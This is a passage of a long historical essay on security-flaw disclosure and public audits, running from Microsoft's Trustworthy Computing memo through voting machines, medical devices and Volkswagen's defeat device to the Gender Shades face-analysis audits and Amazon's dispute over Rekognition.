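Schneier accused Microsoft of belittling flaws in the same way until somebody demonstrated them with code. He ran a security firm, so he was not neutral, but Christopher Budd, a former Microsoft employee, later described much the same habit. Budd joined the response centre in April 2001, when it was still part of the marketing organisation for Windows Server. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalls that product teams resisted fixing flaws so often that he and his colleagues kept a list of the excuses, including that a flaw was "just a theoretical issue". Budd sometimes found himself closer to the outside researchers than to other groups at Microsoft.

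The two sides were closer than their language suggests. Schneier agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal, and he wanted researchers to warn the vendor first. But he also wanted them to publish demonstration code, which was hard to reconcile with Culp's evidence, because code that works well enough to stop a vendor from denying a flaw may also help somebody build a worm.

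### Microsoft from the worms to the Gates memo

On 15 January 2002, three months after Culp's essay, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates emailed all the company's employees about what he called Trustworthy Computing. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. Gates wanted computing to become as reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. He told staff to choose security when they had to decide between adding a feature and fixing a security problem.

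Many observers were sceptical. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company. Microsoft did spend money on it. According to a *New York Times* report cited on a USENIX slide about the memo, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training. Budd says the memo ended the resistance he had met inside the company.

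It is harder to say what caused this change. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) credits the attacks, naming Code Red, Nimda and the earlier "I Love You". Budd says the worms of 2001 pushed his team to breaking point and showed that the company was giving security too few people and too little priority. Michael Howard, who worked on securing Windows, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms also led the company's researchers to start building tools to find security bugs. All three accounts come from Microsoft or its staff, ten or twenty years later, and a company may prefer to say that criminals, rather than its critics, forced it to change. The dates do fit their explanation, since Bugtraq had been publishing flaws for eight years before the overhaul, which came within months of Code Red and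 Nimda.

Customers had complained for a long time as well. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who was surprised that Microsoft was only now "hearing" them. Howard says that in 2001 the worms made some customers rethink their use of Microsoft's web-server software, Internet Information Services (IIS), and Gartner analysts advised companies to abandon it. Microsoft was also about to launch .NET, its new platform for internet services, and needed businesses to trust it with their data. Gates wrote that the company's features "won't matter unless customers trust our software".

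The memo also refers to published flaws, as the weekly reports of new problems "in all kinds of software". Until then, such reports had mainly led to individual patches. Kusnetzky complained that Microsoft kept patching whatever program was in the news and never reconsidered the design that had let attackers in. It seems likely that publication got particular holes fixed, that the worms determined when the larger change came, and that the risk of losing customers made that change worth the money. These causes are connected. If Culp was right that the worms' writers depended on published exploits, then full disclosure did help to change Microsoft, partly by aiding the people who attacked its customers.

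The change did not produce quick results. Over the next two years, the Slammer and Blaster worms did even more damage than the worms of 2001 had.

### What an announced flaw cost the vendor

Schneier wrote in 2001 that vendors suffered no adverse effects for neglecting security. In *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal tested a version of this claim with an event study. They searched leading national newspapers and industry sources for reports of software flaws and measured how the vendor's share price moved when each report came out.

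Analysts usually estimate the expected movement from the way the share has moved with the stock market in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor's shares have typically moved by 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day a newspaper reports a flaw, the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares should fall by 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6% anyway. They actually fall by 1.4%. The difference is the abnormal return:

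abnormal return = actual return − expected return = −1.4% − (−0.6%) = −0.8%

For a company worth $10 billion, this is a loss of $80 million. A single result proves little, because share prices also move for reasons nobody can identify. If the company's return typically differs from its expected return by 2% on a quiet day, a 0.8% loss is not unusual. Averaging over many announcements removes most of this noise. With 100 unrelated announcements, the typical error in the average shrinks to 2% / √100 = 0.2%. Chance would rarely produce an average abnormal return of −0.6%, which is three times that error.

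Telang and Wattal found a statistically significant average loss of about 0.6%. The reaction was clearer than the one Stephan found for car recalls, although the two studies cover different industries and periods.

Journalists do not report every flaw, so the 0.6% fall describes newsworthy flaws and probably overstates the cost of an ordinary one. A worm that was spreading at the time may also have caused part of the fall. An event study cannot detect costs that investors already expected, and by the early 2000s investors knew that software had flaws and had presumably allowed for some of them in the price. A fall in the share price also does not show that managers responded to it, and evidence of that has to come from what vendors did after publication.

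### Whether publication sped up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws with and without public disclosure. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure led them to patch almost 29 days sooner.

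A simple model shows how the 137% increase and the 29-day saving can fit together. Suppose a vendor working in private has a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any given day, which makes the average wait 1 / 0.02 = 50 days. Raising the daily chance by 137% gives 2% × 2.37 = 4.74% and an average wait of 1 / 0.0474, or about 21 days, which is 29 days shorter. The 2% is not from the study and was chosen to make the arithmetic work. The same 137% increase would save more time with a slower vendor and less with a faster one.

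Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The paper suggests that the centre's good contacts with vendors or the value of its analysis may explain this, so private coordination seems to have been useful even though publication added pressure.

Nobody assigned flaws to publication at random, which makes the effect of publication hard to measure. A 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code plotted the study's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and questioned whether the raw curves fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Raw curves can mislead, though. If researchers tended to report the most severe flaws privately, and vendors patched severe flaws fastest, private reports would look more effective than they were. The opposite bias is also possible, since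 a researcher may publish just when a patch is nearly ready. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), addressed the same question. The study remains better evidence than the anecdotes both sides had used in 2001, but the 29-day figure should not be taken as exact.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. The worms Culp cited spread through holes that vendors had already patched, so releasing those patches a month earlier would probably have made little difference, though faster installation might have helped. Gates's memo called for customers to get fixes automatically, and in 2003 Microsoft began releasing its security patches together on a fixed day each month, known as Patch Tuesday, so that administrators could plan for them.

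### Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties

By the end of 2001, most people in the dispute accepted that a researcher should tell the vendor first, as some researchers had long done. eWeek's *Requiem for a Hacker* describes one known as Rain Forest Puppy, who found serious flaws in IIS in the late 1990s and earned respect for dealing even-handedly with vendors and the public. People still disagreed about who should control the date of publication. Schneier wanted the researcher to promise to publish in a few weeks and then keep the promise. In November 2001, Microsoft recruited a group of security companies to support its own approach. According to *limited public disclosure*, an archive at the University of Fribourg, the coalition, later called the Organization for Internet Safety, had issued a second version of its guidelines for reporting flaws by September 2004. The guidelines stressed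 close collaboration in good faith.

This is coordinated disclosure, which differs from the system of 1988 by setting a deadline. A vendor that knows the flaw will become public in 45 days has a reason to act even if the researcher publishes nothing before then.

Deadlines do not suit every flaw. In October 2001 a research group at Oulu University in Finland found a problem in code that a great many network products shared, and decided not to publish because the problem was so large. CERT/CC took over coordinating the fix and, according to Crypto-Gram (2002), said publication took so long because so many vendors were involved. A strict 45-day deadline would have exposed the customers of every vendor that had not finished its fix. But each exception gives other vendors a precedent for asking for more time. Granick (2005), in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, warned against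 going further and restricting publication in general. She noted that other sciences had considered such restrictions and had either rejected them or adopted only narrow, voluntary ones.

Some vendors later began to pay for reports through bug bounties, which AI companies have since copied for jailbreaks. Microsoft dates its programme to 2011 and had paid out more than $40 million by 2022. Unlike Bramah, which offered its 200 guineas because it expected nobody to win them, a company that runs a bug bounty expects to pay regularly. It no longer claims that its product has no flaws, and instead claims that it will fix the ones people report.

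This changed how people read a long list of published flaws. In 2001 Schneier could cite Microsoft's steady stream of them as a reason to doubt its future products, and Gates wanted far fewer. Twenty years later Microsoft presented its totals as an achievement. Its response centre had examined more than 70,000 potential flaws reported by outsiders and partners, and had issued more than 7,600 entries for the public catalogue of known flaws. Software as large as Microsoft's certainly contains mistakes, so a vendor that published none would be either hiding them or not looking. A list of fixed flaws at least shows that people are searching for flaws and reporting them, and that the company responds.

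A long list of published flaws does not show that software is good, because careless programming and a growing product also produce one. James Forshaw, a researcher who won one of Microsoft's first bounties, thinks that usable flaws have become harder to find since 2002 but that there are more places to look for them. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned that progress towards trustworthy software would be harder to judge than a list of features. A customer comparing two vendors can learn little from how many flaws each has published, but more from whether researchers or attackers found them first and how long the fixes took.

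## Voting machines, medical devices and diesel cars, 2003 to 2017

A company that distrusted Microsoft in 2001 could at least consider another supplier, but voters have to use the machine their election office has chosen, and few patients choose the make of their pacemaker. Governments decide whether such products may be sold or stay in use, so an outsider who finds a flaw in one can try to persuade officials to act. Outsiders did this several times between 2003 and 2017, with voting machines, cars and medical devices, and the products took anywhere from days to years to change.

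### Diebold's leaked code

The Florida recount of 2000 discredited punch-card voting in the United States, and Congress provided money to replace it. Many states and counties bought direct recording electronic (DRE) machines, usually touchscreens, which store votes in memory. Most models left no paper record to recount if somebody tampered with the software. Buyers relied on the makers' assurances and on official certification, but nobody published the analyses behind the certificates or the machines' source code.

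Source code for Diebold's AccuVote-TS machine turned up on the internet, where the writer Bev Harris drew attention to it. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) examined nearly 50,000 lines of the code, releasing their first findings in July 2003, when 37 states used Diebold's voting systems. They found that an ordinary voter could cast any number of votes without the software detecting it, and that a poll worker could change votes or work out who had cast them. They judged the system unsuitable for a general election and recommended machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to check.

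The newest code in the study dated from April 2002, so Diebold's newer machines might have been better. Kohno and colleagues also did not have the program that added up the results, so they could not tell whether it would detect problems such as more votes than voters.

Maryland and Ohio then hired three firms to conduct independent reviews of Diebold's machines. Kohno and colleagues report that these reviews supported the findings and showed that many of the flaws remained in recent versions, including the machines Maryland had just bought. The reviews settled whether the findings applied only to older code, which the original researchers could not have done without access to newer machines. One of the firms, RABA, also carried out some of the attacks in a mock election.

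In 2006 researchers at Princeton University built working attacks on the same model and showed that malicious software on a single machine could steal votes with little risk of detection. Diebold's reply and the researchers' answers appeared on Freedom to Tinker, a blog the researchers wrote for. Diebold said that local officials protected the machines with security tape and numbered seals, which would reveal tampering. The researchers answered that their paper had already explained why seals would not prevent the attacks, and that Diebold had not claimed they would.

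Diebold also cited "numerous, stringent accuracy tests" and security analysis by third parties. An accuracy test shows that a machine counts correctly when nobody interferes with it, which the researchers had not disputed. The argument about seals was more relevant, because it concerned whether an attacker could get to a machine. Bramah & Co. had similarly objected in 1851 that no thief could fix Hobbs's apparatus to an iron door without being discovered. But voters, unlike the lockmaker's customers, can't guard the equipment themselves and have to trust that thousands of strangers have checked the seals.

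### California's review

California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, who approved the state's voting systems, commissioned her own review in spring 2007. According to Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, teams from the University of California spent two months on systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Unlike the researchers of 2003, they did not depend on a leak. They examined the hardware, source code and documentation, and how well disabled voters could use the machines.

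Bowen announced her decisions late on 3 August 2007. She withdrew approval from the systems and then reapproved nearly all of them with conditions. Friedman, a journalist who campaigned against electronic voting, reported that each polling place could use only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, mainly for disabled voters. According to Government Technology, a withdrawal could affect only elections held at least six months later. The presidential primary was on 5 February 2008, so Bowen met the deadline by two days. Even so, Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* reports that many counties scrambled to work out how to hold the primary.

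The California Secretary of State's official page, *Top-to-Bottom Review*, explains that Bowen designed the review partly to restore public confidence in elections. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier objected that the page put confidence ahead of the machines' actual security, and he asked for real evaluations instead of "feel-good fake tests". His worry was reasonable, since an official who wants to reassure people has a motive to ask easy questions. But this review led to restrictions that made voting harder to organise, an unlikely result if its only aim had been to reassure people.

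Schneier also complained that vendors faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate, and predicted that more would refuse. He had to update the post a day or so later, because Bowen had completely withdrawn approval from InkaVote Plus, the system Los Angeles County used, after its maker, ES&S, had not submitted it in time. This left ES&S worse off than the vendors whose machines the testers had broken into. A regulator who wants access to products needs a rule that penalizes refusal, because otherwise the vendor with the most to hide gains the most by refusing.

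### Virginia and the hacking conference

Virginia had been trying to phase out paperless voting machines for ten years before hackers gave it a reason to move faster. Edgardo Cortés, the state's elections commissioner, described this effort to a group of members of Congress in *Congressional Election Security Task Force Testimony* (2017). A 2007 law stopped local governments from buying more direct-recording electronic machines (DREs) but let them keep the ones they had. In 2014, about 114 of the state's 133 localities were still using them. The governor asked for $28 million to replace the machines, but the legislature refused. Localities had to pay for new machines themselves, and generally only the poorer and more rural ones kept the old models.

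The first withdrawal followed the state's own testing, not work by outside hackers. After widespread problems in the 2014 election, Cortés's department discovered that one model, the WINVote, was running with its wireless network switched on, and asked the state's information technology agency to test the machine. An employee with no experience of voting equipment manipulated one from an office down the hall. The state withdrew the WINVote 55 days before a primary in June 2015, and about 30 localities had to find replacements. Despite predictions of "certain failure", the primary went ahead without trouble from the new machines.

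In July 2017 the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas opened a Voting Village, where visitors could attack real voting machines. The Virginia Association of Counties reported that hackers breached several common models and that media coverage of this led Virginia to start a security review. Someone at the conference had also posted the password for a system in use in the state. The organisers' *DEF CON 25 Voting Village Report* (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2017) is dated September, after Virginia had begun its review.

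The state now needed to test five systems but could not force anyone to supply them. Local officials lent four. Nobody, including its maker, would provide the fifth, the Hart eSlate. Cortés then asked the technology agency whether it would vouch for the machines if somebody disputed an election result. The agency would not give an unqualified yes.

That question meant the state could withdraw the machines because its own experts would not vouch for the results. It did not have to show that anyone had altered a vote in Virginia or was likely to. On 8 September, 59 days before the election, the State Board of Elections voted unanimously to withdraw all DREs at once, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines*. The decision affected 22 localities, according to the official announcement reprinted in Election Academy's *Virginia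 Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017). All of them had new equipment by 24 October.

A 2016 law already required localities to stop using DREs by July 2020, so the hackers probably brought the decision forward by less than three years. The board acted on evidence from the state's own tests, not from the hackers, and the full results are confidential. Virginians who wanted to know how bad the machines had been therefore had to trust the agency, just as buyers in 2003 had to trust the certifiers.

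### Whether voters lost confidence

Cortés called the withdrawal essential to keeping the public's trust, but other officials have worried that publicity about hackable machines makes people doubt elections. The Netherlands is a good place to test that worry, because nearly everyone there voted by machine and the exposure was very public.

Duenas-Cid (2024), in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*, reconstructed the Dutch case from interviews with most of the parties but could not reach the manufacturers. In 2006 Amsterdam adopted voting machines, and a well-known hacker who found one at his polling station started a campaign called "We don't trust voting computers". The manufacturers maintained that the machines were built only for voting. The campaigners went on television, showed how somebody could manipulate the results, and reprogrammed a machine to play chess. The government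 had never seen the software and could not explain how it knew the results were right. It had relied on certification against rules that covered things like water damage but hardly mentioned deliberate manipulation.

The Netherlands returned to paper ballots in 2008. The voting machines gave off a signal that could reveal a vote to someone with the right equipment up to 25 metres away. This flaw, rather than the one shown on television, decided the legal question because the Dutch constitution protects the secrecy of the vote but not the accuracy of the count.

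Public opinion changed much less than policy. In national election surveys, the share of voters with high trust in the machines fell from 84% in 2006 to 69% in 2010. But in 2010, two years after the machines were withdrawn, 47% still preferred them and only 24% preferred paper. Slightly more people considered the machines more trustworthy (27%) than considered paper more trustworthy (22%). The surveys were four years apart and cannot isolate the effect of the broadcast, but they hardly suggest a collapse of confidence. Duenas-Cid suggests that people trusted the machines because they trusted Dutch institutions, and that they did not follow the expert debate. He considers this dangerous because it means people will happily use an insecure system.

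Experiments in this area have mostly dealt with false stories about elections. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) concerns inoculation, or preparing people in advance to resist misleading claims. In its part on voting machines, participants rated their confidence before and after on a scale from 0 to 10. Among 412 people in the placebo group, average confidence in their own ballot fell from 7.93 to 7.36, and confidence in ballots across the country fell from 6.81 to 6.52. Among 436 people who received the treatment, confidence in their own ballot fell from 7.94 to 7.53. These falls are modest and may partly result from asking the same people the same question twice. They are also weak evidence of how accurate news of a real flaw would affect confidence. Such news might reduce it more because officials cannot refute it, or less if officials then replace the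 machines.

### A Jeep, a drug pump and a pacemaker

By 2015 cars and medical devices were also networked computers, and a software flaw in one could injure somebody. That July, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a reporter from *Wired* was driving it on a motorway in St. Louis. They disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic.

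This was largely coordinated disclosure. The pair had told the car's maker, Fiat Chrysler, months earlier, and the company had released a patch a few days before the article came out. But owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer, and few had any reason to know about it. Three days after the article, the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It stressed that it knew of no injuries, that such an attack took great skill and long preparation, and that publishing instructions for it was inappropriate. Even if true, those points would not have helped a driver whose car was attacked on a motorway. The patch already existed, but the publicity led to a recall, which obliged the company to tell owners and let NHTSA check that it did.

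A week later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump. Someone with access to a hospital's network could have changed the dose of drugs the pump delivered into a patient's bloodstream. The researcher Billy Rios had reported flaws in another Hospira pump to the US government in 2014. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any attack on a patient. This was the first time the agency had advised hospitals to stop using a device because of its computer security. Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for other reasons, which made the decision easier.

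MedSec, a small security firm, believed that it could attack St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators through the transmitter that patients keep at home. Without telling St. Jude, it took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, in return for a share of the profits. Muddy Waters published a report in August 2016, and St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day. In Telang and Wattal's study, the average fall after the announcement of a software flaw was 0.6%. MedSec said in its defence that St. Jude had a poor record on security and would have buried a private report.

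St. Jude called the report false and misleading and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried to reproduce part of it and found that error messages presented as signs of a successful attack could also appear on a device working normally. For some months, doctors had good reason to be unsure whom to believe. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the transmitter had flaws that could let an intruder reach a patient's implant, and announced a patch. It knew of no patients harmed and advised patients to keep using the devices. In August it approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

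The finders' financial motive made their report less credible on its own than the same report from people with nothing to gain, because someone who has bet against a share profits when other investors are frightened, even if the report is wrong. It also let St. Jude talk about the motive instead of the flaw. But St. Jude had at least as much money at stake in its denial, and once the FDA had checked the transmitter, neither side's motive was relevant to whether the flaw was real. The motives still mattered in judging MedSec's conduct, since patients spent more than four months knowing of a possible danger for which they had no remedy.

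Reputation can have the same effect when finders are not after money. One of Duenas-Cid's interviewees recalled people wondering "who are these troublemakers?" when the Dutch campaign began, while another thought that if this particular hacker was worried, he should worry too. Hobbs had been selling a rival lock. In each case, outsiders argued about the person as long as they could not check the result.

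### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars to Americans as "clean diesel" and certified to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they met the limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and aggravate asthma. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to know how European diesels performed on American roads, and Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) of West Virginia University tested three of them for the council. They used portable equipment that measures a car's exhaust as it drives, on routes chosen to cover varied conditions. The work exposed Volkswagen's claim, though the people behind it were not looking for fraud. The researchers' centre, CAFEE (2019), later said that the award for the work was about $69,000 and that serendipity had played a major role.

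One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Yet the Volkswagens passed the official test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The researchers had shown a discrepancy, which might have had an innocent cause such as a faulty part.

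According to the U.S. Department of Justice's statement of facts, which accompanied Volkswagen's guilty plea, the company's engineers realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that met the new American emissions limits and would also sell. The official tests followed published driving patterns, so the engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns, kept emissions low during a test and let them rise on the road. American law calls such software a defeat device. Some engineers objected, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In 2013 another supervisor approved a refinement that also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because it is not turned when a car is tested on rollers. The company later added the refinement to cars already on the road while telling customers that the update was an improvement.

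When Volkswagen learned of the road tests in March 2014, its managers decided to hide the software and appear to cooperate. For about a year and a half they gave the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that they knew would not address the cause. CARB ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, but it was still deceived in March 2015, when Audi staff assured it that the group's larger diesel engine did not have the problem. That engine also had a defeat device, and CARB approved it for sale the day after Audi's assurance.

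Regulators finally forced the story out by threatening not to certify the 2016 models. Managers wrote a script to continue the concealment at a meeting with the California Air Resources Board (CARB) on 19 August 2015, but one employee ignored it and explained that the cars behaved differently on the rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that on 18 September the EPA issued a notice covering about 482,000 cars and credited the university's tests with raising the question.

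### A flaw and a deception

The EPA told owners that their Volkswagen diesels were legal to drive and posed no safety hazard. A hacked Jeep or pacemaker threatened its owner far more directly, but neither Fiat Chrysler nor St. Jude faced consequences as severe as Volkswagen's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total is about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees, and the company had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years.

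The size of these sums reflects pollution and the cost of dealing with the cars as well as dishonesty. The remedies also differed in kind. The regulator needed to know only whether the patch worked after the Jeep hack, but Volkswagen's admission meant that EPA could no longer assume a car that passed the test would behave the same way on the road. EPA had relied on that assumption to certify every manufacturer's cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency added screening for defeat devices on 25 September 2015, a week after its notice. The settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment that had been used to detect its cheating.

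Many cases lie between a flaw and a deception. Kohno and colleagues found comments in Diebold's code showing that its engineers knew of some specific weaknesses, but not of the faults in the overall design. A company in that position tells buyers less than it knows if it keeps assuring them that the machine is secure, even though it did not build the machine to cheat. In 2009, after problems with another version of the company's vote-counting software, California Secretary of State Bowen tried to address this by announcing that she was sponsoring a bill to make vendors report undisclosed flaws when they discovered them. The bill passed its first committee by three votes to two.

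Deception also slows the response, as the dates suggest.

| Product | Outsiders' findings | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold machines in California | July 2003 | Restrictions, August 2007 | 4 years |
| Volkswagen diesels | March 2014 | Notice of violation, September 2015 | 18 months |
| Hospira pumps | 2014, reported privately | FDA warning, July 2015 | About a year |
| St. Jude transmitter | August 2016 | FDA confirmation and patch, January 2017 | 4½ months |
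| Virginia's DREs | July 2017 | Withdrawal, September 2017 | 6 weeks |
| Jeep | July 2015 | Recall by the maker, July 2015 | 3 days |

Six famous cases are too few to establish that officials got faster, and in the two quickest responses the remedy was ready beforehand. Fiat Chrysler already had its patch, and Virginia had replaced the WINVote two years earlier and knew that vendors could supply new machines in time. California had to organise its own examination first, and in the Volkswagen case the regulators spent most of the 18 months on explanations that the company knew to be false.

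### What the scandal cost other German carmakers

When one producer fails in public, its rivals may gain customers from it, or they may lose customers too because buyers start to doubt the whole group. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) uses the Volkswagen scandal to test which effect was larger for the other German carmakers in the United States.

Part of their method is called difference-in-differences. Comparing German makers' sales before and after September 2015 would not be enough, since the whole car market might have changed at the same time. The method therefore subtracts the change among makers that the scandal should not have affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales of the other German brands fell by 10% while sales of comparable brands from elsewhere rose by 5%. The estimated effect is

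−10% − (+5%) = −15 percentage points

This method is accurate only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the scandal. If German luxury cars were already going out of fashion, for example, it would wrongly attribute the effect to Volkswagen's conduct. Bachmann and colleagues combined the method with a demand model, which estimates how much buyers value each car from their choices and the prices they face.

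They found that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on a car from the other German makers by $2,057 on average, and that this spillover reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. That percentage is relative to what the makers would have sold without the damage to their reputation, not to their sales the year before.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues put the total loss for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. That total also reflects buyers who gave up on diesels altogether, which made the loss larger, and buyers who switched from Volkswagen to another German brand, which made it smaller. Damage to reputation was the main cause in this version too. The two versions measure somewhat different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in both the rivals lost more than they gained.

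BMW was also hurt by the scandal, although its car had done well in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. Buyers who knew that had a reason to think better of BMW, but many buyers apparently knew only that a German carmaker had cheated.

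## From face-recognition audits to the first chatbot jailbreaks, 2018 to 2023

Road tests could expose Volkswagen because the law already limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, but no such limit applied to software that analyses faces. Some leading sellers did not publish how often their products made errors, so outsiders had to build their own test to find out.

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, whose skin types were classified by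 a dermatologist.

The products had an overall accuracy of 87.9% to 93.7%. But the error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%, while for darker-skinned women it ranged from 20.8% (Microsoft) to 34.7% (IBM). Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test but at least 61% of each product's errors. Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that error rates reached 47% for some groups of darker-skinned women, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

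Poor photographs could have explained some of this, since the pictures from the African parliaments tended to be less sharp. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were as good as the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

The audit refuted an assumption customers might have made, that a product with good average accuracy works about equally well for everyone. It hardly contradicted the companies, because they had claimed so little. Microsoft's documentation warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

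### What changed at the companies the audit named

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 without telling any of them which other companies they had tested. *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. This was coordinated disclosure with a delay of 52 days, a week longer than CERT/CC had allowed software vendors.

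IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, while Microsoft and Megvii took a little over six months. IBM's chief scientist for research, Ruchir Puri, recalled that he had answered Buolamwini "pretty much right away" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times by training and testing the software on more varied photographs and improving the classifier.

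Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, checked such claims by repeating the test in August 2018. They added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
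| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies from the first audit had improved, most of all on the group their products had served worst. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors together helped, because once one company reacted, the others would look bad if they did nothing. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men but did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the other three companies' products had a year earlier.

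Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group for what happens without publicity. Raji and Buolamwini had no figures for either company from 2017, so they could not tell how much either had improved. The study of German carmakers could make a similar comparison because it had sales figures for both groups from before and after the scandal. The publicity also reached beyond the companies in the first audit. The head of Kairos had responded to it in public, and his product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

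The improvements may also be smaller than they look. The first paper explained how to assemble the photographs, so a company could have rebuilt the test and tuned its product to those 1,270 faces. Volkswagen deliberately did something similar with emissions tests, but engineers can do it without meaning to cheat, by working on the problem they know somebody will measure. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this and suggest testing the products on a different set of faces.

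A company's reported error rate can depend heavily on which answers it counts. In IBM's own version of the test, the new product misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate that Raji and Buolamwini found. But IBM counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. The first audit had found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so this threshold may have removed many of the hardest cases from the count.

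### Amazon's dispute over method

Amazon, which sold its product Rekognition to police, attacked the follow-up study as soon as it came out. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, called the study misleading. He objected that it had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, while police use facial recognition, which looks for a matching face in a collection of photographs. He also wrote that the researchers had used a version that Amazon had since improved and had not reported a confidence threshold, although Amazon advised police to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence.

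Wood also described Amazon's own tests. In one, Amazon used more than 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant differences in how accurately the latest version classified men and women. In another, the software compared photographs of members of parliament with a million other faces and made no false matches at the 99% threshold. Wood did not give error rates for each ethnic group, so readers could not check the first result.

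A product can be bad at guessing somebody's sex and good at matching faces, as Amazon said, but the two tasks may share a cause of error, such as training data with too few dark-skinned faces. Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the product to police. They argued that bias in one kind of system was a reason to worry about the other.

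In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published better evidence from tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. The results supported the researchers' general point but did not settle the argument about Rekognition, which Wood had said nobody could download for testing outside Amazon's systems.

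The dispute over thresholds dated back to at least 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, and Amazon replied then, too, that police should use a higher threshold. Gizmodo reported a 39% error rate for non-white members, but this seems to be a mistake. Eleven of the 28 false matches would be 39%, so the figure is probably the share of false matches that involved non-white members, which is much less alarming.

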